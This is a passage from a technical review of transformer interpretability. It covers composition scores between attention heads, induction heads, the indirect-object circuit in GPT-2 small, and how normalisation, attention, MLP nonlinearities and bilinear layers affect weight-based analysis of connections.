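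To correct for chance, Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes from each pair's score. Richard Wang instead calculated the exact mean and variance of the chance score for every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many scored that far below it. After training, 70 to 89 percent were that far above or below chance. For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs scored above chance and 34 percent below it. In a pair below chance, the earlier head writes mostly into directions the later head doesn't read. Value composition was below chance in 65 percent of pairs. In two models with public training checkpoints, the high scores appeared within the first thousand steps and the low scores appeared later.

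Beating chance is too easy a test for a trained model, since almost half of all pairs in GPT-2 small pass it. Wang therefore also compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind that were the same number of layers apart. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, of which at most 5 percent are expected to be false positives.

### Induction heads

Key composition explains how induction heads work. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the vocabulary splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D". An induction head predicts "urs" in four steps:

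1. At the position of the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes a vector that encodes "D".
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its key at "urs" from a stream that now includes this vector.
3. At the second "D", the induction head's query encodes the current token, "D". It matches the key at "urs", so the head attends there.
4. The induction head's OV matrix copies "urs" and raises its logit.

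If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model. Their composition figure showed significant key composition between one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. It showed no significant query or value composition. The second-layer heads were induction heads, and they worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

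A high composition score alone could not have shown that these heads match tokens. The Frobenius norm squares every entry, so a head that attends to repeated tokens and one that avoids them can have the same score. The full product W_Eᵀ W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E keeps the sign. It is a table that compares each possible current token with each possible token before the attended position. Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of this table. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises the scores of the same group. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive both for the induction heads' tables and for the tables that describe what these heads copy.

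The researchers had chosen these heads for their high key composition, but this choice would not have made the eigenvalues positive, so the test was not circular. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of matching or copying but not proof, because some matrices with only positive eigenvalues lower the scores of particular tokens for themselves.

The composition figure later turned out to be wrong. To save time, the team's software reordered products of matrices, relying on the rule that AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. They don't always have the same Frobenius norm. For example, if A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0], with semicolons between rows, then AB is zero but BA has norm 1. The software had accidentally measured how much the later head's query draws on the same subspace that the earlier head moves information into. Induction heads score very high on this measure, while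 other kinds of composition score very low. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head was as important as before, but the model had more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Splitting heads into components

Composition scores were much harder to interpret in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested them on a circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this one in 2022 by intervening on the running model. It performs indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

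Duplicate-token heads in this circuit detect that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads use this information to make mover heads attend less to "John", so the mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name. But Merullo and colleagues found that composition scores for pairs of heads known to interact were not reliably higher than those for random pairs.

They therefore split each head's matrix into its singular components and scored the components separately. This can help because, by the formula for C², a whole head's squared score is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their shares q_l. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components. If one of them scores 0.22 with a later head, about six times the chance level of 0.036, and the others score at chance, the whole head scores only 0.045, which is close to chance.

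The inhibition heads showed this pattern. Component 8.6.2 (layer 8, head 6, component 2, all counted from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for its head when paired with the mover head 9.9. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its components.

Merullo and colleagues then checked whether these components affect the model's behaviour. They measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent. The average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value. The connection to the mover head therefore ran through components that were not the heads'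 strongest, and a score for the whole head can miss such a connection.

Splitting did not help with key composition, since no component stood out between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which also applies the singular value decomposition to attention, suggests a possible reason. It notes that some heads detect whether two tokens are identical rather than test for a few particular directions. An induction head has to match almost any token, so its signal probably needs many directions.

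### How much of the circuit did the weights reveal?

Merullo and colleagues reported that they could find almost the full circuit in the weights without running the model. They started from component 7.9.6 of a known inhibition head and looked for earlier heads with high scores into it and later heads with high scores from it. The heads of the known circuit stood out more clearly than without the decomposition. However, they judged this by eye and gave no recovery rate. They also needed the earlier experiments to choose the starting point and to recognise the right answer.

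The search also found a new connection. Component 8.3.0 scored highest of any component with the query side of mover head 9.9, although the published circuit did not include head 8.3. This head seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. For example, after a sentence about pork, it attended to "pork" from "eating" but much less from "drinking". Across 84 such pairs, its attention averaged around 35 percent for suitable nouns and 5 percent for unsuitable ones.

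The effect on the mover head was less clear. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the same words from 9 to 12 percent on average, but the effect was inconsistent across texts. Reading the weights had identified a connection to test, but not its function.

Yamagiwa and colleagues later measured how well weights alone identify the heads involved in this task. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small and checked how early the 36 relevant heads, out of 144, appeared in the ranking. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking because a quarter of the heads are relevant. The original composition score averaged only 0.265 across the three types of composition. It reached 0.352 for key composition and did no better than chance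 for the other two.

The projection kernel, an alternative to the composition score, ignores singular values and measures only how much the two heads' subspaces overlap. It adds up the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles, which are the angles between best-matching pairs of directions in the two subspaces. The sum ranges from 0 to 64, with a chance level of 64²/768, or about 5.3. The kernel averaged 0.395 in GPT-2 small and outperformed the composition score there and in two other small models. The two measures agree closely across all pairs of heads, but hardly at all on the pairs that either one ranks in its top 3 percent, which are the ones a researcher would examine.

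Yamagiwa and colleagues also criticised the composition score for depending on how the model is written down. Changing the stream's coordinates with an invertible matrix M leaves the product of the weights the same but generally changes the norms in the denominator. Standard steps for simplifying a model's weights changed the scores substantially. M can also change the projection kernel, because it can change the angles between subspaces, but rescaling a head's weights does not affect the kernel.

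### Later work on head connections

Researchers have continued to look for narrow channels between heads since *Talking Heads*. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applied the decomposition to the much larger Llama-70B. It studied heads that pick out list items meeting a condition, such as being a fruit, and found that they do this using small subspaces of their queries and keys. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the singular components as gates. A head transmits information between two tokens when they together activate a strong component of its QK matrix and the attended token activates a strong component of its OV matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) replaces singular components with learned ones and scores how strongly pairs of them interact within a head, a step towards splitting attention scores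 into pairs of features.

Richard Wang returned to whole-head scores and used them to map the entire model. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous-token head, had the highest key-composition score into each of the five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues had found no outstanding component for this head, so whole-head scores may suit signals spread over many directions.

Wang also grouped heads by their connections and found a community of 30 that contained all five induction heads. To test this community, Wang repeated a block of random tokens and measured how much better the model predicted the second copy. Holding the 30 heads' outputs at their average values removed 94.7 percent of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. Doing the same to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 percent. Grouping heads by their weights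 therefore identified heads that contribute to copying but that the usual test for induction heads misses.

High scores between heads many layers apart are harder to interpret. Wang found that selected connections become more common with distance and took this as a sign of long-range communication. Yamagiwa and colleagues saw the composition score's tendency to be higher for distant pairs as a drawback because it obscures how information moves through the layers. Removing a whole community cannot show which interpretation is right, because it does not test the individual connections.

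Merullo and colleagues could not cleanly calculate query and key scores for models with rotary position embeddings. These models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single QK matrix covers every distance between tokens. Many recent models also let several heads share the same keys and values, which produces ties between their scores.

### Small models and graph learning

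Researchers can also study composition in small models trained for a single task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the task to sequences such as "John Mary John", which the model must complete with "Mary". A one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly. One head promoted both names, and the other promoted the correct name and suppressed the wrong one. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so this version of the task does not require composition.

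A model with two layers of one head each did use composition. Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's query, value or key matrix, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percent for the query, 93 percent for the value and 27 percent for the key. In the abstract, Adhikari credits interactions between queries and keys, but these ablations suggest that queries and values mattered more. A weight score might have been less informative than the ablations because the stream and the heads all had eight dimensions, so the heads had no separate subspaces to use.

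Tan and colleagues used virtual weights to train a program to predict which connections in a model belong to the circuit for a given task. They represented each model as a graph of components, with separate query, key and value connections into every attention head. For each connection, they multiplied the earlier component's activations by the virtual weights to compute what it passes to the later component. They also carried gradients back through the same weights to show how changes in the earlier component would affect the result. The program was a graph neural network, which lets neighbouring connections exchange information.

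The effects of two connections into the same nonlinear component do not simply add up. A score for one pair of heads at a time cannot capture this, so exchanging information is useful.

Tan and colleagues trained the network on 25 combinations of model and task with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC, roughly the chance that a connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it, was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without any exchange between connections. An existing method called EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did better than both. When the network could select no more connections than the true circuit contained, a median of only 53 percent of its choices were correct, and it found 46 percent of the circuit.

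The test models also favoured virtual weights. Fifteen of the 16 came from InterpBench, an existing benchmark of transformers trained to imitate short programs, so that the correct circuits are known. Tan and colleagues trained the remaining one in the same way and left out the benchmark's two indirect-object cases. None of the models had normalisation layers, so multiplying by the virtual weights gave the exact message between two components, without the varying scale factor of ordinary transformers.

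## What must be frozen, removed or replaced before weights alone describe a connection?

Unlike Tan and colleagues' test models, nearly all language models in use have normalisation layers, along with softmax attention and MLP activation functions. All three are nonlinear, so a product of weights describes only the computation between one nonlinear step and the next. To describe a connection that crosses one of these steps, an analyst can freeze the step at the value it took on one input, remove it from the model, or replace it with something easier to multiply out.

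### Folding normalisation into the weights

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the stream before every read:

```
LN(x)  =  γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ  +  β
```

The numbers μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of x. The vectors γ (the gain) and β are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, the other common choice, leaves out μ and β.

Most of this formula is linear. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, and applying the gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. A component that reads through LayerNorm therefore receives

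```
W_in LN(x)  =  (1/σ) · W_in diag(γ) C x  +  W_in β
```

Before computing any virtual weights, an analyst can replace W_in with W_in diag(γ) C and add W_in β to the reader's bias. After this folding, both kinds of normalisation only divide by σ, as Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

Folding the normalization gain into the reader's weights has no drawback, and leaving it out can give wrong answers. In the three-dimensional example, source A writes (1, 0, 1) and reader P reads with (1, 0, −1), so their virtual weight is zero before folding. If the model uses RMSNorm with a gain of (2, 1, 1), P in effect reads with (2, 0, −1), and the virtual weight is 1.

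The remaining factor 1/σ varies with the input, but every source at a given token shares it. If one neuron contributes twice as much as another to a reader's input, that ratio is the same for any σ. We can therefore use virtual weights to rank the sources at one token without knowing σ.

Other comparisons do depend on σ. The reader's bias is not divided by σ, so a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 and a weighted input of 3 before normalisation receives 0.5 when σ is 2 but −0.25 when σ is 4, which leaves it inactive. In an attention head, each key is divided by the σ of its own position. Two positions that hold the same vector times different constants therefore get the same score, although the longer vector would score higher without normalisation.

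Some models also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream. The gain of this second normalisation folds into W_out, but its scale, which is computed from the layer's whole output, remains. Neurons in the same MLP layer share this scale, so it doesn't change the ratios between their contributions, but between neurons in different layers the ratio changes from input to input. An analyst therefore can't compare a layer-3 source with a layer-10 source from the weights and activations alone. The same problem affects attention heads in different layers.

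### What a frozen scale misses

The scale also depends on the sources. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), a component wrote the (3, 0) part, and a reader uses only the second coordinate. For simplicity, let normalisation divide by the vector's length, which is 5, so the reader receives 0.8. The component's virtual weight to this reader is zero, but removing the component leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, and the reader receives 1. The component therefore lowered the reader's input by 0.2 by making the vector longer.

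*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freezing the scale matters at the last normalisation step of GPT-2 small. It computed each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, once with the scale frozen and once by subtracting the head's output and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences, the two results differed by 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. The frozen figures still split the existing logit correctly among the heads, but they poorly predict what happens when a head is removed.

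Some neurons work almost entirely through the scale. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer, write large vectors that raise σ, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Their virtual weights to the logits don't show this effect. They show only a roughly equal change to every logit, which softmax ignores. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three such neurons in GPT-2 medium at their average activations, the loss rose. The same intervention had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

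### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Replacing σ with a constant removes the varying scale. σ varies little between most tokens, so this looks feasible, although σ is much larger for the first token of a text and the end-of-text marker. But when Heimersheim froze every scale in GPT-2 small at once, the model broke irreparably, with a loss that stayed far above 20 or became NaN.

Heimersheim succeeded by freezing the scales one at a time, with some training after each step. The normalisation before the MLP layers was frozen first, then that for the queries and keys, then that for the values, which were more sensitive, and then the final normalisation. The exceptional tokens had their own constant until near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning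 but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended LayerNorm removal to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Because the earlier method did not scale, they added a training penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. On web text, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.014 to 0.067 higher than equally fine-tuned models that kept it. Longer training did not close the gap.

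The largest model also failed severely on a very small number of sequences. These raised its average loss on the Pile to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, its loss was only 0.025 above the original's.

In a model without LayerNorm, a folded virtual weight is the exact strength of the direct connection for every input, so the frozen-scale error falls from 49 percent to zero. Heimersheim also took the small loss as evidence that freezing scales in ordinary models probably hides no important behaviour. The confidence neurons are evidence against this. GPT-2 can learn to do without a varying scale, but the original model uses one, and the fine-tuned models are noticeably overconfident without it. The fine-tuned models also differ in other ways. In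 GPT-2 medium, for example, the vector at the first position normally grows to several times its earlier length in one layer, and this growth disappears. Findings about connections in such a model therefore need to be checked in the original. Both papers tested only GPT-2, whose MLP layers lack the gates that most current models have.

### Freezing attention patterns

Path expansion already relied on frozen attention patterns, which make an attention-only model linear from tokens to logits if the normalisation scales are fixed too. If a source writes the vector o at position j and a reader at position i reads with the vector r, a head connects them with the weight

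```
A_ij · (rᵀ W_OV o)
```

Only the attention share A_ij depends on the input. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the connection or switch it off but never reverse its sign.

With several heads, the sign of the total can change with the attention shares. If the bracketed part is 3 for one head and −2 for another, shares of 0.8 and 0.1 give 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, while shares of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. The weights alone therefore do not determine whether this source excites or inhibits the reader.

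The greater drawback of freezing is that it leaves out why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". Their graph for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". This attribution is correct, but it omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which an induction head uses to find where to attend.

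The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice example. Asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They had to look for the features by hand because the graph misses features that act by directing attention.

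Path expansion splits an attention score into pairs of terms from the query and key sides. An analyst could do the same with features if the normalisation scales are fixed, but the number of pairs makes this difficult. With about a hundred active features per position, a single head has about 10,000 pairs for every two positions. The relevant matching may also be spread over several heads, so that no single head can be interpreted alone.

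### One ReLU neuron on two inputs

An MLP neuron is harder to freeze than an attention pattern, because the nonlinearity acts on the signal itself. Take a source with a virtual weight of 2 to a ReLU neuron, which in turn has a virtual weight of 3 to a later reader. The source has activation 1 on both of two inputs, but the rest of the text contributes different amounts to the neuron:

| | Rest of the neuron's input | Total input | Neuron's output | Slope | Source-to-reader weight |
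|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 |

The stored weights are the same in both rows, but the connection through the neuron is present only on the second input, because of what other components wrote.

For a whole MLP layer, the connection from earlier units to later ones is a product of two virtual weight matrices with a diagonal matrix S(x) between them:

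```
(W_in^later W_out^MLP) · S(x) · (W_in^MLP W_out^earlier)
```

S(x) holds the slope of each neuron's activation function at the current input. For ReLU neurons the slopes are 0 or 1, so a layer with n neurons could in principle have 2ⁿ different versions of this product. Which version applies depends on the input, because the weights fix only the two outer matrices.

### Linearising with gradients

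Backpropagation computes this product for one input, so nobody has to write it out. The resulting gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but larger changes can move a neuron across its threshold. On input 1 above, the gradient predicts that doubling the source's activation has no effect on the reader. In fact, doubling it raises the neuron's input to 1 and increases what the reader receives by 3. On input 2, the gradient predicts that removing the source reduces what the reader receives by 6. The actual reduction is 3, because the neuron's output cannot fall below zero.

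Softmax causes a similar error. Elhage and colleagues warned that when an induction head puts almost all its attention on one token, the gradient with respect to that token's key is small, so a gradient method would attribute little of the effect to the preceding token that made the match. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores are 6 and 0. The first gets 99.8 percent of the attention. The gradient predicts that lowering the first score to 0 would reduce this share by about 1.5 percentage points, but it would actually fall to 50 percent.

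Attribution patching uses gradients in this way to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from a different prompt. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas measuring the effects directly needs a separate forward pass for each activation tested. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a main source of its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects on 480 prompts for indirect object identification, replacing the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. The estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the other nonlinearities, at least for replacements as large as the whole residual stream at one position.

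### The stop-gradient Jacobian

In their attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues replace MLP layers with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer's output using sparsely active features. This avoids differentiating through the MLP layers. The only nonlinear steps left between two features are attention and normalisation, which they freeze.

The weight from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

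```
w(s→t)  =  Σ_ℓ  r_tᵀ J_ℓ o_s,ℓ
```

The vector r_t is what t reads with, and o_s,ℓ is what s writes at layer ℓ. The sum is needed because these features can write at several layers. J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how the stream at t's position and layer responds to a change in the stream at s's position after layer ℓ.

Ameisen and colleagues compute J_ℓ with a stop-gradient on the attention patterns, normalisation scales and original MLP outputs, so backpropagation treats them as constants. J_ℓ is then the sum of all linear routes from s to t, as in path expansion, with each head's step divided by the frozen normalisation scale applied to that head's input. If s and t are at the same position and no head connects them, J_ℓ is the identity and the formula gives the ordinary virtual weight.

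These weights are exact for the frozen model, where t's input is a fixed amount plus the sum of each source's activation times its weight. Because this sum is linear, a weight gives the correct effect of any size of change in its source's activation, provided the other features keep their activations. The contributions of all sources, including the embeddings, the constant terms and the part of each MLP output that the transcoders don't reproduce, add up to t's actual input on that prompt.

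In the real model, an intervention can also change the quantities the calculation holds constant. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the source's position. Through this head, the source contributes 0.5 × 12 = 6 to the target, and everything else at that position contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. The frozen model predicts that removing the source will reduce the target's input by 6. But if the source also drew the head's attention to that position, removing it might lower the attention share to 0.1. The target would then receive 0.1 × 10 = 1 instead of 11, a loss of 10, assuming the attention that shifts to other positions adds nothing to the target.

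The scale can change as well, and an inactive feature can become active. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. They found that the discrepancies grow from layer to layer, and they suspect that the missing normalisation is why the predicted sizes of effects are less accurate than their directions.

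### MLP layers without an activation function

A different solution is to build the MLP so that its weights describe it fully. Many current models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two linear readings of the stream together after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer leaves out that function:

```
output  =  P ((L x) ⊙ (R x))
```

L and R are the two reading matrices, and P writes the result. The layer is still nonlinear, but it only multiplies pairs of inputs and adds up the products. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) collect the coefficients of these products in a third-order tensor, a table with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs.

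For a reader with reading vector r, this tensor reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and the layer's contribution to the reader is xᵀ Q x. If one source writes o₁ with activation a₁ and another writes o₂ with activation a₂, the two together contribute

```
a₁² (o₁ᵀ Q o₁)  +  2 a₁ a₂ (o₁ᵀ Q o₂)  +  a₂² (o₂ᵀ Q o₂)
```

The brackets contain only weights and hold for every input, up to the normalisation scale. They describe a connection through the layer as a virtual weight describes a direct one, except that they describe pairs of sources. With a stream of width 512, as in one of the models that Pearce and colleagues trained, the tensor has about 67 million distinct entries, although the layer has only about 3 million parameters.

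Pearce and colleagues make Q readable by splitting it into eigenvectors v_i, which are at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues λ_i. The contribution becomes a sum of squares, Σ λ_i (v_iᵀ x)², without any products between different eigenvectors. A reader that needs two inputs at once shows how this works. The product x₁x₂ equals

```
½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)²  −  ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²
```

If only x₁ is present, the two squares cancel. If both inputs equal 1, the second square vanishes and the result is 1.

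Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature responds when negation, as in "not", occurs together with features that promote negative words, and it promotes positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A score computed from only their two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation when the feature is active. They picked this example because it was clear, but in three language models most features had a correlation above 0.75 with such a two-eigenvector score.

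The method can also recover an algorithm without data. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear image classifier to answer "true" for pictures that resemble a hidden target digit or its negative. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue was enough to perform the task and looked like the target digit.

In deep language models, however, researchers still have to supply meaningful directions to read. Pearce and colleagues obtained theirs from sparse autoencoders, networks trained on the model's activations, so this part of the analysis depends on data. The results also depend heavily on how well the autoencoder is trained. In one model, training it 16 times as long raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while barely changing its reconstruction error. An eigenvector also may not represent a single property.

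Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than SwiGLU, the usual gated layer. In models of about 30 million parameters, bilinear layers reached a loss of 1.337, while SwiGLU reached 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data and 1.336 after the same training time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the useful structure of the weights, but with a function of this kind, a tensor no longer describes the layer exactly.

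*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, instead identifies the main obstacle as the need to train a bilinear model from scratch, because deployed models use gated layers with an activation function. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that an existing model could be converted with less training. SwiGLU's activation function becomes linear when one of its parameters is set to zero. They gradually lowered this parameter in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and then continued training, using 400 million tokens in all. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

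### Making the whole model polynomial

Later work also replaces softmax. In bilinear attention, a head computes two sets of scores with separate queries and keys, then multiplies them position by position. The results need not add up to one. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models of about 500 million parameters. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well, and the model that also had bilinear attention needed about 4 percent more batches of data to reach the same loss. However, that model had about 10 percent more parameters, and smaller versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for softmax. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention performs between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax attention.

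If normalisation is also left out or handled separately, the entire model is a polynomial, and a single tensor of weights determines its output for every input. This tensor is too large to read directly. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply inputs four at a time, so with a stream of width 512 their joint tensor would have about 35 trillion entries.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, show that some questions about a model's full tensor can be answered layer by layer without writing it out. They compute a similarity between two models' tensors that equals 1 only if the models compute the same function, up to a positive factor. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary pictures missed the change, but the tensor similarity detected it and traced it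 to the right class. The similarity reveals differences even on inputs that no one has tried, but it does not explain the connections responsible for them.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it fixes or changes | Valid for all inputs? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding centring and gain | Nothing | Yes, up to a scale | None |
| Freezing the normalisation scale | Scale from one run | No | 49% average error in heads' direct effects, GPT-2 small |
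| Removing LayerNorm | One constant scale per step | Yes, in the new model | Loss up by 0.014 to 0.067 on web text |
| Freezing attention | Patterns from one run | No | Omits why heads attend; no single figure |
| Gradients | Slopes at one input | No | Errors persist without LayerNorm |
| Transcoders | MLP layers replaced | Yes, for direct connections in the substitute | Half of top predictions matched in an 18-layer model |
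| Bilinear MLP layers | No activation function | Yes, for pairs of sources, up to a scale | Loss of 1.337 against 1.321; about 0.05 when converting TinyLlama |
| Bilinear MLP layers and attention | No softmax either | Yes, apart from normalisation | About 4% more training data |

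## Why are virtual weights between MLP neurons noisy?

Neurons are the obvious units for a table of virtual weights because every transformer with MLP layers already has them. Each entry is the dot product of an earlier neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector, after folding in the normalisation gain. Elhage and colleagues struggled to form hypotheses about what most neurons do, except about 5 percent of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had reasons to expect neurons to be easy to interpret. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with single neurons, and a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

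Two problems make the table of virtual weights hard to read. The vectors of unrelated neurons overlap, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so even a strong weight may connect two neurons that have no single meaning. Solving either problem, by widening the stream enough to remove the overlaps or by giving each neuron one meaning, would not solve the other.

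### Gated neurons have two input vectors

GPT-2's neurons have one input vector each, but neurons in the gated MLP layers of most current models have two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call them the gate vector and the linear input vector. The activation function, usually Swish, applies only to the gate reading. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid:

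```
activation  =  Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)
```

Each source therefore has two virtual weights to each gated reader, a gate weight and a linear weight. Adding them together would be meaningless, because the reader multiplies its two readings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, derive how the two combine. Let g and u be the gate and linear readings on some input, and hold the sigmoid factor s at its value on that input. A small rise in the source's activation then changes the reader's activation by that rise times

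```
s × (u × gate weight  +  g × linear weight)
```

Suppose the gate weight is 0.5 and the linear weight is −0.2. If g and u are both 1, the bracket is 0.3 and the source excites the reader. If g is 3 and u is still 1, the bracket is −0.1 and the same source inhibits the reader.

The sign of a linear weight means little by itself. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing both a neuron's linear input vector and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged. This reversal flips the sign of every linear weight into the neuron and every virtual weight out of it. An analyst therefore has to check the receiving neuron's output vector before calling a linear weight excitatory.

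### Chance overlaps in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, so any two layers have 9.4 million virtual weights between them. Because the residual stream has a width of 768, the matrix of these weights has a rank of at most 768 and only about 4.1 million free parameters. More than half of the virtual weights therefore follow from the others. Across all pairs of layers, the model has about 623 million neuron-to-neuron virtual weights, eleven times as many as the stored MLP weights that determine them.

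Halfway through the model, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it, or 24 neurons per dimension on each side. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there would be 100 per dimension on each side.

We can estimate the overlaps that this crowding produces by assuming that every vector has length 1 and that unrelated vectors point in random directions. The typical overlap is then 1/√768, or 0.036, the same chance level as for attention heads. Each reader has 3,072 possible sources in any one earlier layer. About 17 of them will have an overlap with it greater than 0.1 in magnitude, and the largest will be near 0.13. Across all 9.4 million pairs between the two layers, about 50,000 will exceed 0.1 by chance.

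A real connection of 0.3 would stand out in this table, since it is more than eight times the typical chance overlap of 0.036. It may not stand out when the model runs, because many unrelated neurons can fire at once. Some push the reader up and others push it down, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number. If 200 of them each fire with strength 1, that total is √200 × 0.036, or about 0.5, while the real source firing at the same strength contributes only 0.3. About 70 unrelated neurons are enough to match it. Normalisation doesn't help, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same scale.

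Training cannot easily remove these overlaps. If a layer's 3,072 output vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the squares of their overlaps with any reader of length 1 add up to 3,072/768 = 4. Ten learned connections with overlaps of 0.3 account for 0.9 of that total. The remaining 3.1 is spread across the other 3,062 output vectors, so their typical overlap is 0.032, barely below chance. These overlaps could be much smaller only if the layer wrote mostly into directions that don't affect the reader.

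### Where trained weights break the assumptions

Trained vectors vary in length. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the size of the output matrices grows roughly exponentially with depth, unlike that of the input matrices. A chance overlap with a late neuron can therefore give a larger virtual weight than a real connection from an early one. If the late neuron's output vector has length 10, a chance overlap of 0.036 becomes a weight of 0.36. Dividing by the lengths would make the two comparable, but it would also hide that the late neuron contributes more to the reading neuron for the same activation.

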